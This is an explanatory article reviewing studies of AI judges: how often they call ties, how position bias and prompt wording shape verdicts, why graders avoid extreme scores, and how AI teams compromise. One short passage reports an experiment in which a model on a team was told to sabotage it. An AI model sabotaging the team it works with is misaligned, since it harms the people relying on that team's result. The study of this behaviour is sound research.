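Four of the datasets record how people answered. From these, the researchers kept questions on which no more than about 70% of people chose the more popular answer. For the other six, they selected mostly by the kind of question. A language model wrote the 100 questions of taste.

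### Four roles

The benchmark tested five models from 2023 and 2024: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model played four roles and could stay neutral in all of them, but what counted as neutral depended on the role.

As an *answerer*, the model replied to the question itself. It could say yes, say no, or call the matter debatable. Its neutrality is the share of replies that took no side.

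For the judging roles, another copy of the model wrote a text of up to 100 words arguing for each answer, and a further copy checked that neither text conceded anything to the other side. A *single-text judge* scored each text out of 10 without seeing the other. Its neutrality is the share of questions on which both texts got the same score. A *pair judge* saw both texts together and chose the better one or called a tie.

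A *debate judge* read a three-round debate between two other copies of the same model. The debaters made opening arguments, criticized each other's arguments, and then replied to the criticisms. The judge named the answer more likely to be correct or called a tie. It judged each debate twice, once with the debaters in each order, and its neutrality is the average share of ties.

### How often the models stayed neutral

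The table shows each model's neutrality, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Model | Answerer | Single-text judge | Pair judge | Debate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | under 1% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | under 1% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |
| Average | 70% | 39% | 6% | 33% |

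Every model was less neutral as a pair judge than as an answerer on every dataset. The difference was largest on matters of taste, controversial questions and known unknowns. The models were neutral on roughly 80% to 100% of these questions as answerers, but the two Llama models almost never called a tie on them as pair judges.

Debate judges were also less neutral than answerers in 46 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. The four exceptions all involved Llama models. The largest was on the linguistic questions, where Llama 8B gave a neutral answer 10% of the time but called a tie in 59% of debates. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that debate may help these models recognise that both sides have a valid case. A bias towards compromise would produce the same numbers, and nobody can tell the two explanations apart without an answer key.

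Single-text judges were also sometimes more neutral than answerers. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave both texts the same score on 82% of the linguistic questions, although only 17% of its own answers to them were neutral. Radharapu and colleagues read the judges' explanations and concluded that models give more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the position a text defends, and often score two well-argued texts equally. The scores were mostly high and typically only about one point apart, so ties were likely. These ties can't be compromises between the two sides, because the judge sees only one text at a time.

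### Do AI judges do the opposite of splitting?

Answerers and pair judges were doing different tasks, so the fall from 70% neutral answers to 6% ties may not mean that AI judges avoid the middle. The answerer had to say, for instance, whether people should become vegetarian. The pair judge had to say which of two AI assistants had written the better reply, considering its helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. A judge can believe that a question has no right answer and still think that one reply is better written.

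When asked about vegetarianism directly, GPT-4o called it a personal choice that depends on health, ethics and culture. When it compared two opposing texts, it preferred the pro-vegetarian one in all three runs, mainly because that text covered more ground and cited the American Dietetic Association and the United Nations. When it scored each text separately, it gave the pro-vegetarian text 8 in all three runs, and the other text 7 twice and 8 once. None of these verdicts shows that GPT-4o had come to believe that people should give up meat.

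The debate judge's task was closer to the answerer's, since its prompt asked which answer was more likely to be correct. But the prompt defined a tie narrowly, as both answers being equally correct or incorrect. A judge that thinks one answer is 55% likely to be correct should therefore name it, so many of the decisive verdicts may only show that the models followed instructions. The judges gave no confidence figures, so a verdict at 51% confidence looks the same as one at 99%.

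The answerers' neutrality also depended heavily on the prompt. When Radharapu and colleagues put questions from nine of the datasets to GPT-4o without mentioning a neutral option, the share of neutral answers fell from 71% to 38%. GPT-4o also sorted these free-form answers into sides. As a judge on the same nine datasets, it called a tie in 32% of debates, almost as often as it answered neutrally when the prompt didn't mention that option.

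Comparing the two kinds of judge that saw both sides suggests the opposite. Ties rose from 6% for pairs to 33% for debates, with increases in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 8B went from almost no ties to 62%. We would expect this pattern if two developed cases drew a judge to the middle, but the prompts differed here too. The debate prompt mentioned a tie four times, and the pair prompt only once, as the last of three verdict codes. GPT-4o's answers show that such wording can matter a great deal.

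An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving the debate prompt to one judge that sees only the opening arguments and another that sees all three rounds. Most of the material for this test already exists, because the opening arguments in the vegetarian example were the same texts that the pair judge had compared. If ties were still rare after the opening arguments but common after the rebuttals, the debate itself would be the cause.

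In another test on those nine datasets, GPT-4o called a tie about 77% of the time when it compared two bare answers, such as "yes" and "no", and 11% of the time when each answer came with an argument. This may not mean that arguments push a judge away from the middle, because GPT-4o could have called ties on bare answers for being equally poor, whatever its view of the question. When it explained its scores for bare answers, the usual reason it gave was that they were too short to be useful.

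A low tie rate can also hide indecision. If an undecided judge always picks the first speaker, swapping the speaking order changes the winner, but the benchmark records two decisive verdicts. Suttle and Lillis saw many such reversals in their legal trials. The tie rates alone don't show how often the same side won in both orders.

Finally, the benchmark can't show whether a model would move towards the midpoint of two sums, because its questions are yes-or-no. An arbitrator who awards 6% when the parties propose 4% and 8% gives them a third figure they can use, but a judge who calls a tie on whether there are parallel universes hasn't proposed a third answer. A model that seldom calls ties might still split the difference on a pay award.

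### Ties depended on the judge, not the debaters

In the main experiment, the judge and both debaters were copies of one model. This makes it more likely that the two cases were equally strong, but a judge might treat arguments in its own style differently from another model's. To check, Radharapu and colleagues had every model judge debates between copies of every other model.

| Judge | Share of ties, across the five models used as debaters |
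|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8–11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20–27% |
| Mistral 7B | 32–38% |
| GPT-4o | 33–40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–65% |

Changing the debaters hardly affected the overall tie rate, so using a single model in the main experiment probably didn't distort that rate much. The debaters made more difference on individual datasets. On one set of moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-4o called a tie in 14% to 49% of debates, depending on the debaters, though the set had only 43 dilemmas. Changing the judge could make ties about six to eight times as common.

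Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges tend to keep their initial stance regardless of who is debating. Tie rates are weak evidence for this, because a judge could favour a different side with each set of debaters and still call the same number of ties. Suttle and Lillis found that the choice of advocate often affected which side won. Both results could be true if the advocates influence which side wins while the tie rate depends mostly on the judge model.

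A stable tie rate doesn't prove bias either. All the judges heard debates on the same questions, and perhaps about the same proportion of those debates were close, whichever model was arguing. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's tie rate was 8% and Llama 8B's was 62% on the same material under the same instructions, so at least one of them was calling ties too rarely or too often.

### Newer models

These five models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) is the closest later test. It covers nine models and 107 contested issues from ProCon, a website that also supplied one of the No-Consensus datasets. Triedman and Shmatikov asked each model to choose between two positions after reading no arguments, equal numbers of arguments for both sides, or more arguments for one side.

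When given no arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a side 83% of the time on gun control, 69% on sanctuary cities and 38% on legal abortion. Any arguments, even balanced ones, greatly reduced the refusals. This fits the finding that models are more likely to take sides when judging other people's arguments than when giving their own views. But refusing to answer is different from judging the two sides equal, and the prompt did not offer a tie as an option.

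Triedman and Shmatikov also found that many models lean strongly one way before reading any arguments. In 39% of the combinations of model and issue, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time. A model can therefore call an issue debatable when allowed to, yet consistently favor one side when it has to choose. If the five older models did this, the move from answering to judging revealed preferences they already had, and the arguments may not have changed those preferences.

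Weaker evidence comes from 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked these models to classify the legal philosophy behind 220 US Supreme Court opinions. For each of 14 questions, such as whether an opinion followed a law's text or its purpose, a model could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three people with legal training answered the same questions.

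All the models chose "Unknown" more often when the three people disagreed. For most models, the most common disagreement with a person was choosing "Unknown" where the person had picked a side. The exceptions were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and one version of GPT-5.6, which more often picked the opposite side. So some recent models avoid taking a side more often than people do when they have a neutral option. But the models were describing a judge's views and didn't have to decide who was right.

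### Is a tie the right verdict?

Calling the judges' decisiveness a fault assumes that they should have stayed neutral. Radharapu and colleagues think neutrality is reasonable for their benchmark, but they accept that people may disagree about whether particular questions belong in it, such as the one about Adam and Eve. They also note that a developer may want a model to take a position on some disputed matters, such as whether drinking alcohol is legal, where the answer depends on the country.

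The human data are inconclusive. On the questions with recorded human answers, the pair judges' verdicts matched the spread of human opinion less well than the single-text judges' did. The comparison counted a tie as half a vote for each side, so a judge who always called a tie would perfectly match an evenly split population. A tie may be a fair summary of that population's views, but the people in it had no neutral option and each picked a side.

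Whether a tie is appropriate depends on what the verdict is for. If it is used to train another model, a judge that always prefers the text in favour of vegetarianism will teach that model to argue for vegetarianism, and a tie would avoid this. But a tie is of little help to somebody who must choose and wants the judge's advice. People also dispute the claims about Covid and the climate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), but those claims have right answers, so a tie on one of them would be a mistake.

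The known unknowns are the hardest to classify, because many of them have a right answer that nobody has found yet. Radharapu and colleagues observed that the judges tended to say "no" when the scientific evidence was mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. They treat this as taking a side, but the judges could also be following a rule that a claim fails until somebody proves it. A civil court that puts the burden of proof on claimants isn't biased against them.

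## AI judges that may call a tie or give a middling score

The No-Consensus Benchmark couldn't show whether its judges called more ties after debates because of the arguments or because the debate prompt contained more about ties. Several other experiments show how much the verdict format alone can affect verdicts, mostly by giving the same judge the same material in more than one format. A format can create split verdicts or hide them. The judges in these experiments compare finished texts or grade work without hearing opposing advocates, so the results show how a judge uses a tie or a scale, not how it reacts to two strong cases.

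### Nearly identical résumés

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) studied whether AI recruiters discriminate by ethnic background. They wrote 20 résumés that met every mandatory requirement for professional jobs in Sydney, and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a closing section about community activities and interests, which could suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine fairly small language models, all free to download, compared these versions with the same résumé without that section. The models saw each pair in both orders, under instructions that forbade, permitted or encouraged ties.

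Seven of the nine models called a tie in at least 94% of résumé pairs when Chen and Xiao allowed ties. Without that option, the models overwhelmingly chose the résumé that came first.

A tie was probably the right answer, so the ties don't suggest compromise bias. The two candidates had the same qualifications and work history, and a hobby is poor evidence of who would do the job better. The wins for the first résumé are what one would expect from judges that see no difference but have to pick one.

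The forced choice also produced what looked like discrimination. When the models had to choose between a minority version and an Anglo one, they chose the minority version only 0.39 times as often. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The gap disappeared once the models could call a tie, so Chen and Xiao consider it an artefact of the format. But a tie option could also hide a slight real preference for Anglo candidates. The models also scored each résumé separately out of 100, and any general difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points. This supports Chen and Xiao's interpretation, though separate scores can miss differences that a direct comparison finds.

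Both order and the closing section influenced the forced choices. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first résumé would choose each version exactly half the time. The models instead chose the résumé with the closing section in 59% to 65% of cases, depending on the section's content. Chen and Xiao attribute this to a preference for complete documents, which the models could disregard when they were allowed to call a tie.

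### Equal scores for unequal texts

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separate scores missed real differences between answers. GPT-5 scored chatbot answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of answers to the same question, and in 66.5% of pairs in the study's main set of similar answers. When GPT-5 read both answers together and picked the better one, it called a tie in only 3.9% of the 7,000 pairs. The prompt allowed ties only for answers that were "truly indistinguishable".

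In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same mark although the reference ratings favoured one. When it compared the same answers directly, it named a winner in almost all of these pairs and agreed with the reference in 78.5% of them, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 66% when the reference ratings were close and 94% when they were far apart. So the equal marks mostly came from GPT-5 using the scale coarsely, and it could tell the answers apart when it had to.

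Averaging repeated scores can recover some of the same information. When GPT-5 scored four answers one at a time to find the best, at least two tied for the top score on 99% of questions. Averaging five scores per answer reduced this to 29%, but raised the share of correct choices only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Scoring answers separately sometimes works better than comparing them directly. In a test with four candidate answers, GPT-5 achieved 69% of the possible improvement over a random choice when it compared every possible pair, and 80% when it scored each answer separately. The older GPT-4.1-mini did worse with both methods, but it also did better with separate scores (26%) than with direct comparison (12%). These tests covered only 40 and 100 questions.

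The judge may affect the pattern of ties more than *The Format is the Filter* (2026) suggests. That paper tested three judges and concluded that the format determines the pattern almost independently of the judge. But when five models scored answers to the same 500 questions, GPT-5.2 gave equal marks in 25% of pairs and the other four in 55% to 61%. The judges of the No-Consensus debates also differed widely in how often they called ties, although they all used the same format. A tie rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the judge and the format.

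### Winners between near-equal texts

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) is more sceptical of direct comparison. He had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times and score each answer 50 times. Both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, and the typical gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet the judges usually picked a winner, and their picks were unstable. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose creates certainty where it has little evidence of a difference.

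His experiment supports this less well than it seems to, because the prompts allowed ties and so the judges didn't have to choose. On three of the pairs, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie. One of those was its least stable pair, where 44% of verdicts were ties and 56% were not. With three possible verdicts, that is not quite the coin flip described in the paper's title.

The instability also varied between pairs. About half of the pairs had nearly constant verdicts, while in the other half nearly a quarter of verdicts departed from the usual one. On at least eight pairs, each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times despite the small gaps in score. GPT-5's results suggest that some of these verdicts reflected real differences that the scores had obscured. But a consistent bias can also produce consistent verdicts, and Yagubyan had no reference ratings to check against. GPT-4o-mini,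 for example, chose the answer labelled A in 21 of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first answer, but concedes that GPT-4o-mini may have been favouring its own writing, because it had written all the A answers.

### When a forced verdict carries information

A forced verdict is informative if the judge can detect a difference between the two sides and that difference outweighs its position bias and random variation. A researcher can measure the first two by asking for the verdict in both orders, as *BayesJudge* (2026) shows with a simple model. Let *p* be the judge's preference for A and *b* its preference for whichever side comes first, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Then

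log-odds of choosing A when A comes first = *p* + *b*,

log-odds of choosing A when A comes second = *p* − *b*.

Suppose a judge chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average is the judge's preference for A, *p* = 0.49, and half the difference between them is the position bias, *b* = 0.90. Without the position bias, the judge would choose A about 62% of the time. The judge prefers A, but the order affects its choice nearly twice as much as that preference does. A researcher who tested only the first order would see 80% and mistake it for a strong preference.

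In Chen and Xiao's forced choices, *p* was close to zero and *b* was large, so the verdicts mostly reflected the order. GPT-5's verdicts on pairs with equal marks agreed with the reference too often to have mostly reflected the order.

*BayesJudge* proves that repeating a forced choice can't show how often the judge would have called a tie. If a judge that must choose picks each side 50 times in 100 trials, it may have found no difference between the sides in any trial, or it may have firmly favored one side in half the trials and the other side in the rest. Researchers have to let the judge call a tie to find out which.

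Researchers can also create ties that the judge never called. They often deal with position bias by showing the judge the two texts in both orders and counting conflicting answers as a tie. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examined votes that combined four answers from the same judge, two in each order. Of the 929 tied votes from one judge, a version of the Qwen model, 905 came from it picking the first text all four times. In a debate, such a vote would look like a split verdict between two strong cases, although the judge had picked a winner every time.

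*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) handles the same conflict differently. Its judges may declare no preference, because forcing a choice between equally good answers would add noise. But when they contradict themselves across the two orders, the program picks a winner at random, so a pair of replies that would count as a tie in another study would count as a win in this one.

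### Ties that hide a real difference

An AI judge may call a tie because the answers are equally good, because it is unsure which is better, or because it fails to recognise a difference. To tell these apart, Zhao, Wang and Chen built pairs of answers for which they had good evidence of the right verdict (*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, 2026). One answer in each pair displayed citations or source labels, which a judge might mistake for quality.

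In some pairs, both versions had the same content, so the judge should have called a tie. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 86% of these pairs. A strict instruction to ignore such features removed this bias, and GPT-5.5 called a tie every time.

In each of 100 borderline pairs, one answer was slightly more specific than the other. At least one of two human annotators called a tie on 96 of these pairs, so it was reasonable for an AI judge to be unsure and call a tie too. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning. Both annotators preferred the fuller answer in 91 of these pairs, so most ties here would miss a real difference between the answers.

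Zhao and colleagues tried five increasingly strict prompts. The table shows how often the judges called a tie on the pairs with a missing step, under four of those prompts and under a two-step procedure.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Strictest prompt | Two-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 9% | 28.5% | 89% | 0% |
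| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 17% | 21% | 85% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 10% | 8% | 74.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 3% | 57% | 48% | 3.5% |

The high figures for the strictest prompt are unsurprising because it required a tie when two correct answers differed only in things like the detail of their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues included it as a stress test. The results for the correctness-first prompt are more informative because it let the judge prefer more complete reasoning when both answers were correct, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek and Gemma still called many ties.

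Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs. The human annotators had called a tie on about 12% of those 42, compared with 9% of all the pairs, so Claude's ties were largely unrelated to theirs.

A warning against one bias led the judges to call more ties on pairs they could tell apart, since the same judges almost never tied on these pairs with the ordinary prompt. A debate designer might give a similar warning, because advocates can win by style. If the judge then called more ties, the cause could be the warning rather than the strength of the two cases.

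The damage seems limited to cases where the answers differ in degree. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the three commercial judges chose the right one at least 93% of the time in the settings that Zhao and colleagues report. Most debate experiments so far have used questions of this kind. A debate about how serious a software flaw is would be closer to the pairs with a missing step.

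The two-step procedure avoided nearly all the unwanted ties. In the first step, each judge rewrote both answers as standard records, with fields for the conclusion, supporting facts, links in the reasoning and anything missing. In the second, it compared the records without seeing the original answers. The judges preferred the fuller answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. But a judge that lists what is missing is already doing part of the judging in the first step, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The procedure also costs more than five times as much as a single comparison.

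One of their control tests also helps explain the résumé results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek compared two identical texts, with a tie allowed, and called a tie in all 1,600 comparisons. Position bias may therefore do a lot of harm when a judge has to choose between equal texts, but little when it can call a tie.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

A judge that gives scores can avoid a firm verdict by keeping away from the highest and lowest marks. Psychologists have long studied this habit, called *central tendency*, in human raters. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found it in AI models that graded a medical test. Doctors who suspect dementia sometimes ask a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues gave four AI models 597 drawings that people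 had already scored, about 100 at each level.

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four. It came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about as often as the best image model the researchers had trained for the task. But its errors were concentrated at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, it scored 57 as 1. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it scored 60 as 4 and only 22 as 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of those 100.

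Any imperfect rater would make some errors towards the centre, because a drawing worth 0 can only be scored too high and one worth 5 can only be scored too low. The trained image model made such errors on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore does make more of them, but the difference is smaller than its figures alone suggest.

Zhang and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that GPT-5 needed examples of what earns a 0 or a 5, so they added 30 scored examples to the prompt, five for each score. The other was that medical language made it score cautiously, so they removed that language. The table gives the results.

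| Prompt | Average error, in points | Drawings worth 0 that got 0 | Drawings worth 5 that got 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale but little at the bottom, where a mistake can mean missing a seriously impaired patient. Removing the medical terms made the scores worse overall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to current models. They suggest that models may have learned it from the people whose ratings guided training, since human raters also avoid extremes. They didn't test this explanation.

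They also argue that GPT-5 could recognise a 5 but was reluctant to give one, because it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4. But GPT-5 may simply have been bad at telling 4s from 5s. It gave a 5 slightly more often to drawings worth 4 than to drawings worth 5, whereas a reluctant rater with good judgement would save its few top marks for the best drawings. The improvement with examples also fits this explanation.

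*MADRAG* (2026), which tested AI systems that grade essays, also found that scored examples helped. When at least one human rater had given an essay the lowest or highest mark, a single AI grader missed that mark by more than 1.5 points on average. Letting several AI agents debate the grade reduced the error somewhat, and adding similar essays with known marks reduced it much more, to about one point. Part of the remaining error may not be a mistake, because the other human rater may have given a less extreme mark.

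AI judges don't always avoid extreme scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models grade chatbot answers from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 and GPT-4o favoured a 4, so neither was drawn to the midpoint of 3. When the prompt included a sample answer with a mark between 1 and 4, several models moved their own marks towards that mark. This resembles the anchoring that Franck and colleagues found in arbitrators, though a judge has more reason to distrust an advocate's figure than a sample in its instructions.

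Central tendency and compromise bias can produce the same score in a debate, but they have different causes. GPT-5 moved most of the worst drawings from 0 to 1, not to the middle of the scale, without hearing any argument. A debate judge with the same tendency would soften its clearest verdicts without turning them into draws. To measure compromise bias with graded scores, an experimenter should first have the judge score the same questions without advocates, then look for any further movement towards the middle after it hears both sides.

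## Compromise when models settle a disagreement without a separate judge

Some of the clearest examples of language models proposing a middle position come from studies of teams of models that have to settle disagreements among themselves. But these models are parties to the disagreement, and an independent judge may behave differently.

### Teams with one expert

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of language models does as well as its best member. They used three exercises that psychologists use with human teams. In two, the team imagines that it has either crash-landed on the moon or lost its yacht to a fire, and it ranks 15 items by how much they would help it survive. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. Each exercise has a correct ranking, and the researchers calculated a team's error by adding up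 how many places each item or candidate was from its correct position.

Each team had four members, all copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini. They gave their opinions separately, discussed the question for four rounds and then voted. In one version, the researchers made one member the expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking. Some teams were told which member was the expert, and their prompts strongly encouraged them to defer to it. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the error the expert made alone.

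| Exercise | Team doesn't know who the expert is | Team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 79% | 82% |
| Lost at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Student president | 99% | 74% |

These figures have standard errors of 8 to 19 percentage points, so they don't show a clear effect of knowing who the expert was. Human teams in earlier studies matched their expert once they knew who it was.

To find out why, Pappu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to label what the members did in 90 discussions where the team knew which member was the expert. A non-expert could defer to the expert or propose a middle-ground ranking, which the paper calls *integrative compromise*. The expert could hold its position or accommodate the others. Two people checked 50 of the discussions and agreed with 94% of the labels.

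In one moon discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heating unit up the list because the team would be on the sunlit side and spacesuits control their own temperature. Another member said both sides had good arguments and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Teams that compromised more did worse relative to their expert. The correlation between compromise and this shortfall was 0.55 in the moon exercise and 0.69 in the student election. Teams that deferred more to the expert did better (correlations with the shortfall were −0.44 and −0.68). The yacht exercise showed the same tendencies, but they were too weak to rule out chance.

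This resembles compromise bias, since the members knew who was better informed and still proposed a position in between. But a team that disagrees stubbornly will probably propose more compromises and make more errors, even if the compromises do no harm. The labels also record what members proposed, not the final ranking. A researcher could measure compromise in the final ranking directly by comparing each item's place with the places the expert and the others gave it before the discussion, which would give a weight like the *w* of the wage experiments.

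### The shortfall on exam questions

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. Here the expert was whichever member did best on each question. The last column of the table shows the score a team would get if it always followed that member.

| Benchmark | Team doesn't know the expert | Team knows | Best single model | Best member on each question |
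|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The paper's best-known result is that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. These figures compare the first column with the last. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, 28% is 41.1% less than 47.5%. According to the abstract, teams fall short even when they know who the expert is, but the range comes from teams that didn't know. Teams that did know fell 24% short on Humanity's Last Exam and beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. However, the researchers had picked the expert for them, using the members' own results on each question.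 Without that help, teams scored within two points of the best single model on every benchmark except MATH-500.

Compromise is also unlikely to explain this shortfall. Most of these questions have a single right letter, name or number, so no answer lies halfway between right and wrong. Three others who are wrong can still outvote an expert.

### Larger teams and a hostile member

In all three ranking exercises, teams fell further behind their expert as they grew from two members to four and then eight, whether or not they knew who the expert was. This is consistent with members giving every opinion equal weight, which would reduce the expert's share from a half to an eighth. A majority vote has a similar effect.

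Pappu and colleagues found a possible benefit of compromise. When they gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's error hardly rose. The other members had no special information. The researchers suggest that blending opinions, which dilutes an expert's knowledge, also dilutes a saboteur's advice. The vote may also partly explain the result, since one hostile member can't outvote three others.

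The same habit would do little to protect a debate judge, because the judge hears only two advocates. If one is dishonest, giving both equal weight moves the verdict halfway to the position that advocate is arguing for.

### Two graders who negotiate a score

Compromise between rankings is hard to measure because there are many possible middles. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied a simpler disagreement, in which two copies of the same AI model, given opposite instructions, discuss a text's score from 1 to 5. The strict grader had to assume that the text was flawed, and the lenient one had to give it the benefit of the doubt. They scored the text separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own four times. The texts were 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles, all of which people had already scored. The table gives average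 scores across six models.

| Who gave the score | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single AI judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict grader alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Lenient grader alone | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Midpoint of strict and lenient | 3.15 | 3.95 |
| Strict and lenient after discussion | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral graders after discussion | 3.25 | 3.96 |

The joint score was the average of the two graders' final scores, but the lenient grader made the larger concession. If both had moved equally, the joint score would have been midway between the scores they gave separately. Instead, it was about 80% of the way from the lenient score to the strict one for essays and 71% for summaries.

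The size of this drop depended heavily on the model. The average of GPT-4o-mini's two essay scores fell from 3.08 before the discussion to 2.45 after it, while the largest Gemma model's stayed between 3.50 and 3.57, close to the human average. Central tendency, the pull toward the middle of the scale, doesn't fully explain the drop, because the average for essays fell past the midpoint of 3.

Song and colleagues conclude that a strict stance dominates a lenient one, but their instructions may have contributed to this result. When the essay graders revised their scores, the prompt required the lenient grader to lower any score it had given without evidence, but only allowed the strict grader to raise a score that was too harsh. The instructions for summaries were more balanced, and the joint score for summaries ended only 0.12 points below the midpoint, compared with 0.25 for essays.

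Discussion between the strict and lenient graders also made the scores less accurate. The root-mean-square error rose from 0.64 points with a single judge to 0.94 with the pair on essays, and from 0.68 to 0.81 on summaries. Two neutral graders did nearly as well as a single judge, so most of the harm came from the opposed roles rather than from discussion. A lenient grader working alone had the smallest error, but that may be because the human raters were generous. The lenient grader was slightly worse than the single judge at ranking the texts correctly.

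Advocates in a debate also have one-sided roles, so the result is a reason to be cautious about letting them negotiate the verdict. The figure they agree on may look like a fair compromise when one of them was just easier to persuade.

### Blame in everyday disputes

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers can blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or say they need more information. Blaming both or neither is a natural way to split the verdict, but it may also be correct, since sometimes both people behaved badly or neither did.

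Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three models judge the 1,000 disputes, out of about 3,000, that most divided Reddit's readers. Each model judged them alone and in discussions with another model. In the first round of one type of discussion, each model gave its verdict before seeing the other's, which makes that round useful for comparison.

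| Model | Both at fault, alone | Neither at fault, alone | Shared verdicts in total, alone | Shared verdicts, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.2% | 8.6% | 17.8% | 10.2–17.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.4% | 14.7% | 33.1% | 29.3–32.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.5% | 9.5% | 34.1% | 12.3–13.8% |

The models mostly blamed one side, even though people disagreed most about these disputes. When the prompt mentioned a coming discussion, Gemini gave fewer than half as many shared verdicts as when it judged alone, and blamed the other party much more often. It had not yet received any arguments, so the prompt must have caused the change. But the prompt for judging alone also described the shared verdicts at greater length, which may have made Gemini more likely to choose them.

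How the models changed their verdicts depended on the pair. When Claude disagreed with GPT-4.1, its most common change was from blaming both sides to blaming only the other party, which was GPT-4.1's most frequent verdict. In discussions between Claude and Gemini, the most common changes were toward blaming both sides. Claude often switched from blaming the other party, and Gemini from blaming the narrator. Some of these changes may be true compromises, in which the models started out blaming opposite sides and settled on both. In other cases, Gemini may just have adopted a verdict that Claude had held from the start.

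Speaking order mattered more than any tendency to assign shared blame. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of disputes with Claude and 0.6% with Gemini. When GPT-4.1 and Claude took turns, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90% of disputes if Claude went first, but Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% if GPT-4.1 went first. A model can agree by copying the previous speaker, without compromising, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that models split the difference.

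*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, suggests that shared verdicts are unstable. Four models judged 2,939 disputes from the forum, then judged them again after small changes to the text, such as an added irrelevant detail, a retelling in the third person or a sentence of self-criticism. About half of the shared verdicts changed, compared with 30% of the verdicts against the narrator and 9% of those against the other party.

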